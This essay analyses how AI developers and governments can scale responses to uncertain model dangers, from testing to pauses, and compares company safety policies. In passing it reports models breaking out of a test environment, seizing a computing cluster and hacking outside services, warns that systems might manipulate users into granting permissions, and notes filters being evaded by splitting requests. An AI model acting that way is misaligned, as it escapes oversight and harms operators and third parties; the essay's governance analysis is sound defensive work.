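A ladder has several steps only if the measures have clearly different ratios of cost to loss averted. If access limits cost 3 instead of 30, their trigger would be 1%, the same as for monitoring, and there would be no reason to introduce the two separately.

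Measures may also work only in combination. Monitoring does little good if a banned user can immediately open another account. If the three measures were useless separately but together averted 900 units for 114, the developer should take all of them once the probability reaches 114/900, or about 13%, and none below that.

In the example with 1,000 models, the ladder saved about 15 units per model compared with a single all-or-nothing threshold. If the ladder's extra meetings, reviews and arguments use up more than that, the single threshold is better. Most of the saving came from monitoring every model. Once both test results were in, no model had a probability between 10% and 40%, so none got access limits without a pause. Routine monitoring plus one sharp threshold would have done just as well. Intermediate steps are useful mainly while a good test is pending or doesn't exist, as is currently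 the case in biology.

A single public line is also easier for rival companies or governments to agree on and verify. It leaves less room to move the line when it becomes inconvenient, as long as the way people judge the decision-maker doesn't reward moving it. Taggart and colleagues describe an Australian target for fire-weather warnings that required forecasters to catch at least 70% of events while keeping false alarms to no more than 40% of warnings. Late in a year with good detection but too many false alarms, a forecaster trying to meet the target would do best to warn only when fire weather was almost certain.

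Weather services use ladders that mostly rise with the severity of the event rather than its probability. In an example by Taggart and colleagues, a service warns of heavy rain when there is more than a 25% chance of 50 millimetres, and of very heavy rain when there is more than a 25% chance of 100. They advise against using different probability thresholds for different tiers of one public warning service. An AI company's ladder can depend on both severity and probability, but then the company has to state whether a higher step means a worse danger or a more certain one. Otherwise the public will probably confuse the two.

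### Does the evidence have to come first?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Many people in AI policy want governments to wait for better evidence, but companies choose what to disclose, and harms that are hard to measure get less study. Engineers can also mistake a run of successes for safety, as they did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, after nine successful launches. Those launches were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 1 in 25 chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row about 69% of the time.

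Companies may have a reason not to look for dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against writing them down, because an opponent could use the documents in court. They also describe how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research in order to delay regulation.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

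Under the cost-loss rule, process regulation has a low trigger because its C is low. It also produces information that improves later decisions. But it averts little harm unless somebody acts on that information, which American bank supervisors often failed to do. Casper and colleagues call the downside of model registration practically negligible, since the likely mistake is some unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for registration, but less so for outside risk assessments, which may need scarce experts and access to unreleased models.

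Casper and colleagues mainly criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which held that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They found its recommendations vague and pointed out that five of its authors had industry affiliations it did not list. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute it. Its central claim is close to what the rule implies, because a measure with a high C is justified only if the probability is high or the measure averts a great deal of harm.

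The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. By 2025, leading advocates of evidence-based policy were also warning that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had exploited uncertainty. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also pointed to if-then protocols in fiscal, climate and disaster policy as a model. Casper and colleagues have the better argument on cheap measures that produce information, and few of their opponents now seem to dispute it. It is reasonable to demand strong evidence for expensive restrictions when L is moderate. But when L is very large, "a high evidentiary standard" can't mean near-certainty, because the rule may justify even a costly restriction at a probability of a few percent.

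### Estimates that nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) describe three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, or calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. Without either, the forecaster can only offer a judgement. They argue that there are no similar events and no good theory for human extinction caused by AI, so forecasters can rely only on judgement.

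The judgements vary enormously. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the upper-quartile estimate among AI experts was 12% by 2100, at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among expert forecasters. Track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are perfect, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Under one standard scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell from their scores which was better.

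They also warn against treating extinction as an almost infinite loss. Under the cost-loss rule, this lowers every trigger to nearly zero, so any hint of danger justifies any measure that might help. A ladder of graduated responses therefore requires a finite loss, L.

This criticism is strong against estimates of extinction risk, and it also weakens any figure for L that includes a large chance of catastrophe. It is weaker against an estimate of the probability that a particular model has a particular capability, because tests can change that estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of capability milestones and allow that risk forecasts may be useful to companies. They worry about governments using risk forecasts, because governments have to justify restrictions to people who reject the estimates. Unreliable estimates don't support inaction either. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting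 AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that prediction is just as hard to check.

One way to handle such estimates is to report how much evidence supports them. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die with three sides hidden. Of the three sides we have seen, one has a star and two are blank. Judging from those, the probability of rolling a star might be one in three. But the evidence supports a "belief" of only one in six, because we know of only one star, and a "plausibility" of four in six, because every hidden side could have a star too.

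Lohn shows that a 25% probability of catastrophe could come with almost no ignorance, or with evidence for and against that adds up to only 0.4%. The simple cost-loss rule treats these two cases alike, but further research is likely to be much more valuable in the second. A developer could also compare both of Lohn's numbers, belief and plausibility, with its triggers. If the belief that a model is dangerous is 5% and the plausibility is 30%, the evidence supports monitoring but not a pause, and the first thing to investigate is whatever would settle whether to limit access. This comparison is only a guide, because the two numbers are not always strict bounds on the probability, especially when experts disagree.

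### Planning without probabilities

Decision making under deep uncertainty is a set of methods for choosing when people can't agree on the probabilities. Planners look for measures that work acceptably in many futures instead of preparing for the most likely one, and they agree in advance on signposts that will make them change course. Mengesha and colleagues give Dutch flood protection as an example. They contrast it with Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the official risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

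Mengesha and colleagues rated what governments would need to be able to do in a range of AI crisis scenarios. Most of the decision rules they tested, from "useful whatever happens" to "insurance against the worst case", produced similar rankings, with coordination between institutions and between countries near the top. When they counted only abilities that would change the course of a crisis, containing a deployed model came first. They had rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, so the ranking itself means little. But if the rules continue to agree this closely as more abilities are rated, a government could begin some preparations before settling any argument about probabilities.

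These methods are less useful for deciding when to restrict a model. Minimax regret, a common rule in the field, picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available. In the ladder example, taking all three measures has a worst-case regret of 114, which occurs if the model turns out to be harmless. Taking only monitoring and access limits has a worst-case regret of 120, which occurs if the model turns out to be dangerous. Because the rule doesn't use test results, it picks a pause for every model, including one that failed every test. If the loss from a pause were 90 instead of 80, the rule would pick only monitoring and access limits for every model.

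Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover when to invest in a response. The framework best suits the preparation stage, when a measure should be useful in many possible futures. Later decisions about a particular model require at least a rough probability.

### Precaution on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument against precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under strong versions of the precautionary principle, regulators must act against any possible serious harm, even without good evidence. Sunstein objected that regulation can also cause serious harm, so the principle forbids both acting and not acting. He argued that people miss this because they think about some dangers and ignore others. Pausing a model that helps doctors or software security teams, for example, may lead to deaths or leave systems open to attack.

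This is a good reason to include every cost in C, including the benefits people lose during a pause, but it isn't an objection to a rule that already compares costs on both sides. Sunstein also accepted special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators consider what the precautions cost.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, applies a related test to AI, requiring stronger justification for an intervention the more it rests on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm or bypasses normal democratic procedures. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restricting models achieves much, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. In the rule, less effective restrictions have a lower r. If a rival's model soon makes access limits a third as effective,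 the limits avert 100 units instead of 300, and their trigger rises from 10% to 30%.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand attacks wherever they come from. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA better and doing more to help hospitals and schools find flaws in their software. These defences are useful even without AI, so little evidence about any particular model is needed to justify them. They also reduce what is at stake. If better defences halved L to 500, the triggers for the three measures would double to 2%, 20% and 80%, and the developer would need to act on fewer models.

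But that argument works only once the defences exist. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little to build them and that a short delay before release can give defenders time to prepare. Their argument about biology also relies on attackers needing practical know-how, but the later reanalysis of the Active Site trial suggests that this is a weaker barrier than it seemed. Until the defences are in place, a developer has to base its triggers on the larger loss.

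## The ladder of responses, from more testing to a pause

The ladder in the cost-loss example had three measures, with invented costs. A developer with a worrying model has at least nine to choose from, and they don't fall into a single order. For example, a pause in training is the most drastic measure, but a company can start one in a day. Protecting a model's weights takes nothing away from customers but can take years.

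The table orders the measures roughly by how much they restrict the developer. The third column uses Ansoff's scale to give the least a developer should usually know before starting a measure, and the last column shows how well Ansoff's scheme fits. Most of the times listed are rough judgements.

| Measure | Nearest category in Ansoff's scheme | What to know first | Time to put in place | Can the developer undo it? | Fit |
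|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further testing and outside review | Inward awareness | Sense of threat | Days to a year or more | Yes | Good |
| Warning governments and rivals | None | Source | Days, if contacts exist | No | Bad |
| Closer monitoring | Outward and inward awareness | Source | Weeks to months | Yes | Good |
| Misuse filters | Inward action to build, outward action to switch on | Concrete form | Months | Yes, except for filtered training data | Good |
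| Weight security | Inward flexibility | Source | Months to about five years | Yes, apart from money spent on buildings and hardware | Partial |
| Limits on internal use | Inward action | Sense of threat | Days to weeks | Yes | Bad |
| Release to vetted users only | Outward action | Concrete form | Weeks to months | Easy to widen, hard to narrow | Partial |
| Delayed release | Outward action | Source | At once | Yes, apart from lost time | Bad |
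| Paused training | Inward and outward action | Concrete form | At once in one company, weeks or more between countries | Yes, apart from lost time | Bad |

Ansoff's scheme fits worst near the top of the ladder. It puts outward action last because a firm can't easily take back a product launch or an exit from a market. For an AI developer, release is the step that is hard to take back, and a delay only postpones it. By Ansoff's reasoning, a developer should need to know more before releasing a model than before holding it back for a few weeks.

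Ansoff also assumed that threats would come from outside the firm. His scheme doesn't include warning others about the firm's own product. It treats most internal measures as preparation, but limiting what a model may do inside the company can itself prevent the harm. Securing the model's weights fits Ansoff's timing, but it isn't one of the cheap early measures his scheme relies on.

### Testing, warnings and monitoring

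Almost any precursor signal, even a single high exam score, justifies further testing because a test commits the developer to so little, though testing prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result. Outside reviewers have less stake in the result than the developer's own staff, but they need access to an unreleased model, and each extra person with access is a small security risk. Government reviewers also need funding. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, roughly the cost of 44 laboratory trials like Active Site's.

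A warning to the government or to rivals makes sense when other people have to act on the danger, for example because rival models will probably have the same ability within months. It takes very little effort if there is someone to call. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose worried employees don't know whom to contact, or when anyone would take them seriously. It recommends a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, and inspectors who work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear plants.

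But nobody can withdraw a warning once others have heard it, and a vague one can do damage. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, worry that people will raise false alarms about loss of control because they don't agree on what it means. They propose grading cases by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop, which would at least let people who issue a warning say how bad things are.

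*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a much stronger kind of warning. A developer whose model fails a set of dangerous-capability evaluations pauses certain work and notifies other developers, who pause related work too. Requiring a pause gives rivals a reason to dispute the test, and a developer with only a suspicion may keep quiet until it is sure. Developers would probably warn each other sooner if the recipients only had to run the same test.

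Closer monitoring of users' requests or the company's own AI agents requires somewhat more knowledge, because the company has to know roughly what to look for. It uses computing power and staff time, and it reduces users' privacy. It can also miss important things. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's models in training had access for months to what amounted to a shared message board. The company noticed only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

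### Misuse filters

Developers try to block misuse at several points. The safeguards in GovAI's August 2026 survey, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, include removing dangerous material from the training data, adjusting the model after its initial training, and monitoring its use. Developers have to filter the data before they train the model and can test it, so the evidence that filtering is needed has to come from an earlier model or a forecast.

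Screening requests is quicker to set up and easy to loosen, but it burdens legitimate users. Suppose one in 100,000 biology requests is malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of the rest (invented figures). Out of a million requests, it stops nine or ten malicious ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones. That burden may be justified once the threat is concrete. If the developer has only a vague suspicion about biology in general, it could build the filter but have it only record what it would have blocked.

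A patient attacker may get past a filter by splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. Filters on requests also do little to stop a model from causing harm on its own initiative. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, warns that no method of preventing misuse is completely reliable.

### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights escapes the developer's safeguards, as does anyone who downloads published weights, and can run the model cheaply. RAND (2024) put the cost at less than half a US cent per 750 words or so for models of that time.

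RAND defined five levels of security. Level 3 is meant to stop insiders and professional hacking groups. Level 4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Level 4 requires giving up much more productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and RAND considered level 5 impossible in 2024. The experts it interviewed disagreed most about these top levels. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

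*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the parts of the fifth level that take longest. The model weights would be kept in specially built facilities, on a network with no outside connection, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At one megabyte per second, for example, a thief would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, which gives staff time to notice the theft. The same limit might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which could be a serious drawback.

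The facilities and new security features in AI chips both take years to plan and build, and a company can influence the chip features only while the chipmaker is still designing them. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach the fifth level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, but that is possible only if the companies have done the slow parts beforehand. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, took RAND's findings to mean that the necessary measures could take five years.

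A developer that waits for a strong signal will therefore have a dangerous model long before it has the security to protect it. One company, whose policy is quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, promised to protect its weights better "if and when" it saw evidence that its models were proficient at dangerous tasks. When the security takes three years to build, this policy leaves the model exposed for three years, though it would be reasonable for a filter that takes two months. IFP notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028, so a company that wants the highest protection by then has little or no time to spare.

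Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, say that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. They drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants and don't break the figure down by measure. Two years is surely too long an estimate for several measures on this ladder and may be too short for the highest level of weight security.

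A developer can start securing its model weights on a weak signal without paying for everything early. It can talk to chipmakers, design the facility and cut the number of people who can reach the weights. RAND generally recommends completing one security level before spending heavily on the next, but a company that has to climb several levels within a few years may need to begin the slowest items in parallel. Money spent on the lower levels isn't wasted if the danger never appears, because they also protect trade secrets. These measures stop being useful once the developer publishes the weights.

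### Limits inside the company

A model can do harm before it is released. In July 2026, as IFP recounts, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Delaying their release would not have prevented this.

Stix and colleagues concentrate on what a company controls directly: where it uses a model, what the model can access and what it may do there. A model that tidies up code has to read the code, but it doesn't need permission to start a training run and probably doesn't need internet access. A company can set these limits without first settling how capable the model is, so they suit weak evidence very well. The main drawback is slower research, since people have to approve steps that the model could have taken alone. Clymer and colleagues want such controls to tighten as AI agents take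 over more of the work. They also propose tools for detecting unauthorised training runs and a plan for shutting agents down.

A waiting period is a cruder limit. Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Two weeks is long enough for quick tests but far too short for an uplift trial. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a legal rule that would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. The rule would slow progress most when models are improving fastest. The public would probably also get a model before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research. That would give society more warning of what is coming, but it is a strange arrangement if the main worry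 is misuse by the public.

Limits on internal use do not protect against theft or dangerous customers. They may also weaken, since Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting those systems more permissions.

### Vetted users, delays and pauses

Releasing a model only to vetted users suits a capability that has legitimate uses but is dangerous if misused, such as finding flaws in software. The developer needs a fairly concrete idea of the threat to decide who should get access. Restricting access reduces the developer's revenue, and small organisations without the right contacts may miss out even if they need the model as much as large ones. It makes sense to start with narrow access, because widening it later is easy but narrowing it is hard once customers have built products on the model. Vetting won't stop a dishonest employee at an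 approved company from misusing the model.

A developer can impose a delay immediately, but the cost depends heavily on the timing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, with "real commercial consequences". Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced a delay to its next model in November 2026, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). That is evidence against assuming that investors always punish a delay, but it doesn't show that this one cost Anthropic nothing.

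A delay also achieves little unless somebody uses the time. In the November case, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

A pause in training needs a stronger case, such as evidence that the next model will have a dangerous capability that existing safeguards can't contain. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose one with almost no preparation, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. It sees this as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume. Companies might still stockpile data for later training runs, and human researchers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, so progress could jump when the pause ended. A pause can also come too late. *Technical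 Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that once dangerous systems exist, limits on training matter less and governments have to concentrate on how people run those systems.

A pause can be partial. In another of AI Futures Project's options, companies reserve 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for improving their models. They must also publish the safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors then don't have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company gains little from capability research that it must share with its rivals.

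A company that pauses alone doesn't stop anyone else. *The scramble*, a forum post, sketches how the United States might reach an interim deal with China in two to four weeks, which would give the two countries about three months to negotiate a better one. These timings are guesses, and they seem optimistic for governments that have prepared nothing.

### What to prepare before the danger is clear

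Governments have the same trouble with lead times. In their August 2026 pilot, Mengesha and colleagues compared decision rules and also studied which abilities a government can't improvise in a crisis. They collected nearly 30 scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biology and hacking. For each, they asked whether the government would need a given ability, whether it could improvise that ability in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored how well the ability would work and how much it would harm others.

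The team rated 13 abilities and found that 12 generally needed advance preparation. They paired every ability with every scenario, and in 62% of the loss-of-control pairs a government would need the ability and be unable to improvise it. The figures were 38% for biology and 36% for hacking, apparently because existing institutions can do part of the work. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities at once, so a government that had prepared most of them might still fail. If that holds up, buying preparations one at a time, starting with the cheapest, is a mistake.

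The pilot's result may be unreliable because the pilot covered only 13 of 65 abilities, each rated at most twice, and the researchers did the rating themselves.

Two of their recommendations look worthwhile in almost any future, however small the sample. A government can name in advance the institution that will lead in each type of crisis and check that its officials have working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. Mengesha and colleagues cite research showing that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis and COVID-19, rather than beforehand.

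IFP similarly chose 23 proposals that should cost little or bring other benefits even if automated AI research turns out not to be very dangerous. Better testing and stronger defences against hacking and disease fit that description. Tighter export controls on chips fit it less well, because they cost the sellers money and their benefit depends on whether an American lead makes the world safer. A developer's equivalent preparations are testing capacity, tight permissions for AI agents, a list of people to call and the lower levels of security for model weights.

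### Stepping down

A developer should relax a measure when the evidence no longer supports the reason for it. In the earlier example, the model with a 14% chance of being dangerous got access limits, and failing the harder test would lower that chance to 7%. By then the developer has spent 6 units setting up the limits, so keeping them costs only the remaining 24, and they are worth keeping until the chance falls below 24/300, or 8%. At 7%, the developer should lift them and keep monitoring. The gap between 8% and the original trigger of 10% also keeps the developer from switching the limits on and off with every small change in the estimate.

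Better safeguards can also justify moving to a less restrictive response. A stronger filter may make wider access safe, and defenders may have repaired the software flaws that a model could exploit. A few months without incidents is weaker evidence, since the current restrictions may have prevented them. Fixed waiting periods have a weakness because the passing of time is not evidence of safety. A 14-day wait ends on schedule whatever the tests have shown, unless somebody has the power to extend it.

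*Coordinated Pausing* sets a clear rule that developers resume work only once they reach certain safety thresholds. But someone has to judge whether they have reached them, and the team waiting to ship the model badly wants the answer to be yes. The AI Futures Project would give outside assessors the same access as employees and combine their estimates using the same weights for every company. It also describes putting a named person inside the company in charge of withdrawing models from internal use.

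Tightening a measure should probably be easier than relaxing it. One person should be able to tighten a measure on thin evidence, because colleagues can reverse that within days, but relaxing it should require a second, independent signature. A second signature would be excessive for routine monitoring, but it should be the minimum before a company publishes model weights.

Government measures tend to stay in place. An official who lifts a restriction takes the blame if something goes wrong, while other people lose out if it stays, and some of them will never know what they missed. Plans also outlast the reasons for them. Mengesha and colleagues cite 15 American planning scenarios from the mid-2000s, 12 of them related to terrorism, that kept shaping the government's list of the abilities it needed long after the threats had changed.

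A company's own restrictions are more likely to lapse, because the company bears the burden of keeping them. Mengesha and colleagues think commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint unless someone verifies and enforces it. A restriction can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. For example, one team might get an exemption to meet a deadline, and other teams might then ask for the same, until the limit gradually stops applying.

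A review date helps with both problems, as long as everyone knows beforehand what happens if it passes without a decision. A company's own limits should then stay in place, because managers who want them lifted will ask, and few outsiders would notice if they expired. There is a stronger case for letting a government restriction expire unless officials renew it on fresh evidence, because officials bear little of the burden it imposes.

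## How company threshold policies treat doubt

A company can make its restrictions harder to drop by publishing the conditions under which they apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 companies that had done so by the end of 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Such a policy is a graduated response only if it also specifies what the company does while it is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold.

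### Three policies compared

The table below uses Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, and the versions of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies that METR compared. OpenAI was reportedly rewriting its policy in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it still used the Critical level in September, according to its *Path to Astra*.

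| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | One threshold each for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment |
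| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | Internal governance councils |
| What triggers a level | The company's overall judgement; for AI research, an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress | The company's judgement, based on tests, that a model fits the written description of the level | Early-warning tests set below the level, then a fuller assessment |
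| If the evidence is unclear | Anthropic argues its case in a Risk Report, and no new measure follows automatically | OpenAI may treat the model as if it had reached the level | An early warning leads to a response plan |
| Closest standard of evidence | Cannot-rule-out until February 2026, now a case-by-case argument | Cannot-rule-out, at the company's discretion | Early warning |

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's board.

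In all three policies, the levels mainly describe how bad a danger is. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process through connected equipment without human help. Critical is therefore a worse danger than High, whereas Ansoff's levels rise as knowledge of the same danger improves. A graduated response needs both kinds of scale, because someone has to decide what the company does when it is 5% sure that a model has reached High, and what it does when it is 50% sure.

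The companies also chose fixed baselines, which is a strength. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023 as the baseline. Without a fixed baseline, each new model could seem to add little danger because the previous one was already dangerous.

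### Three standards of evidence

Amazon's policy comes closest to requiring proof. As METR quotes it, the company applies safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. This standard is easy to defend to customers, but evaluations in biology may never meet it.

Google DeepMind instead runs early-warning tests with an alert level below the real threshold, to give itself time to act before a later model reaches the threshold. In 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro model set off the alert for hacking. The company concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards in response. Of the three companies' procedures, this is the most like Ansoff's, because a weak signal leads to inquiry and preparation rather than full action.

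The cannot-rule-out standard reverses the burden of proof. Anthropic moved towards it in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In the same revision, it dropped its fixed sixfold safety margin because the science of testing was too immature to show how large the margin should be.

The earlier example with 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, shows how much these standards differ. No model had more than a 50% chance of being dangerous, so a company that demanded proof would act on none. A company that considered danger ruled out only when its probability was below 5% would apply safeguards to all 630 models that passed the easy test, including 90 of the 100 dangerous models and 540 harmless ones. With a 10% threshold, it would apply safeguards only to the 108 models that passed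 both tests and would miss 46 dangerous ones.

"Cannot rule out" can be a very cautious standard or a fairly relaxed one, depending on how small a chance a company treats as zero. None of the three policies gives a figure. Early-warning tests require a similar choice about how far below the threshold to set the alert. A company could use both standards, because early warnings account for models that improve between tests and the cannot-rule-out standard accounts for inconclusive tests.

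### Acting without proof in 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 could do this. It had clearly ruled out the danger for every earlier model, but said it could no longer do so because its models' knowledge and abilities in this area had steadily improved.

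The safeguards included filters that block dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways around the filters. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its systems, to slow anyone trying to steal the model's weights.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for a user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations for them, and took action against the accounts of users who kept trying.

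OpenAI gave graded warnings about biological threats before it introduced stronger safeguards. METR recounts that the company rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models as medium risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. OpenAI later described versions of deep research, a tool for long online investigations, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. But it removed the medium level from its policy in April 2025, so the policy no longer provides for this sequence of warnings.

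Both responses were in the middle of the response ladder. The companies added filters and security but still released the products, which is roughly consistent with the cost-loss rule when a danger is plausible and the measures are fairly cheap and reversible. The later laboratory trial showed neither that the danger was real nor that the safeguards were unnecessary.

Critics of Anthropic focused on the timing of a change to its security standard. On 14 May, eight days before the release, the company narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal a model. Previously it had excluded only those working for the most capable states. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological threat came from large numbers of users getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft.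 This argument is plausible for novices, but it would have been more convincing if the company had made it a year earlier.

Karnofsky later wrote that people at Anthropic had disagreed about what the security standard was for. Some thought it should stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Karnofsky was unsure whether the filters had been worth the effort. Many teams had to build them into products, keep them cheap, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and get business partners to run them too.

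The filters also had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic initially missed and disclosed in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report of that name. Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known weapons, though the rating was still no higher than "low". A precautionary decision can be right and still protect people less than everyone assumes. A policy should therefore require the company to check its safeguards after switching them on, as well as to decide when to switch them on.

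### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy looked like a promise to stop if the company lacked adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called it a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without such safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which omitted that commitment.

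Anthropic's main argument was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It said that if one company paused and the others did not, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a second reason for it, which was that the old policy created enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. The policy tied its higher thresholds to protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the protection ready by then without slowing development so much that it amounted to a pause. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky denied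 that Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

This is a serious problem for any policy that attaches a severe measure to a single threshold. If one answer would trigger that measure, people will look harder for the other, and unclear evidence makes that answer easier to defend. Smaller measures introduced in stages reduce this pressure, because admitting to a 20% chance of danger has milder consequences than admitting that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic reduced the pressure mostly by removing the severe consequences.

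### What the new policy requires

Version 3.0 and its successors separate what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It now only recommends that the industry adopt security at RAND's fourth level, which is meant to protect against leading state hackers.

The cannot-rule-out standard has mostly moved to the recommendations too. Anthropic thinks that, at each threshold, a developer should have to make a strong argument that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known weapons but does not guarantee it. It says of the recommendations in general that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

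Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, its term for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

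Neither promise covers a close race in which some companies have weak safeguards, the situation that originally worried Anthropic. In that situation, Anthropic would only "strongly consider" a pause. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

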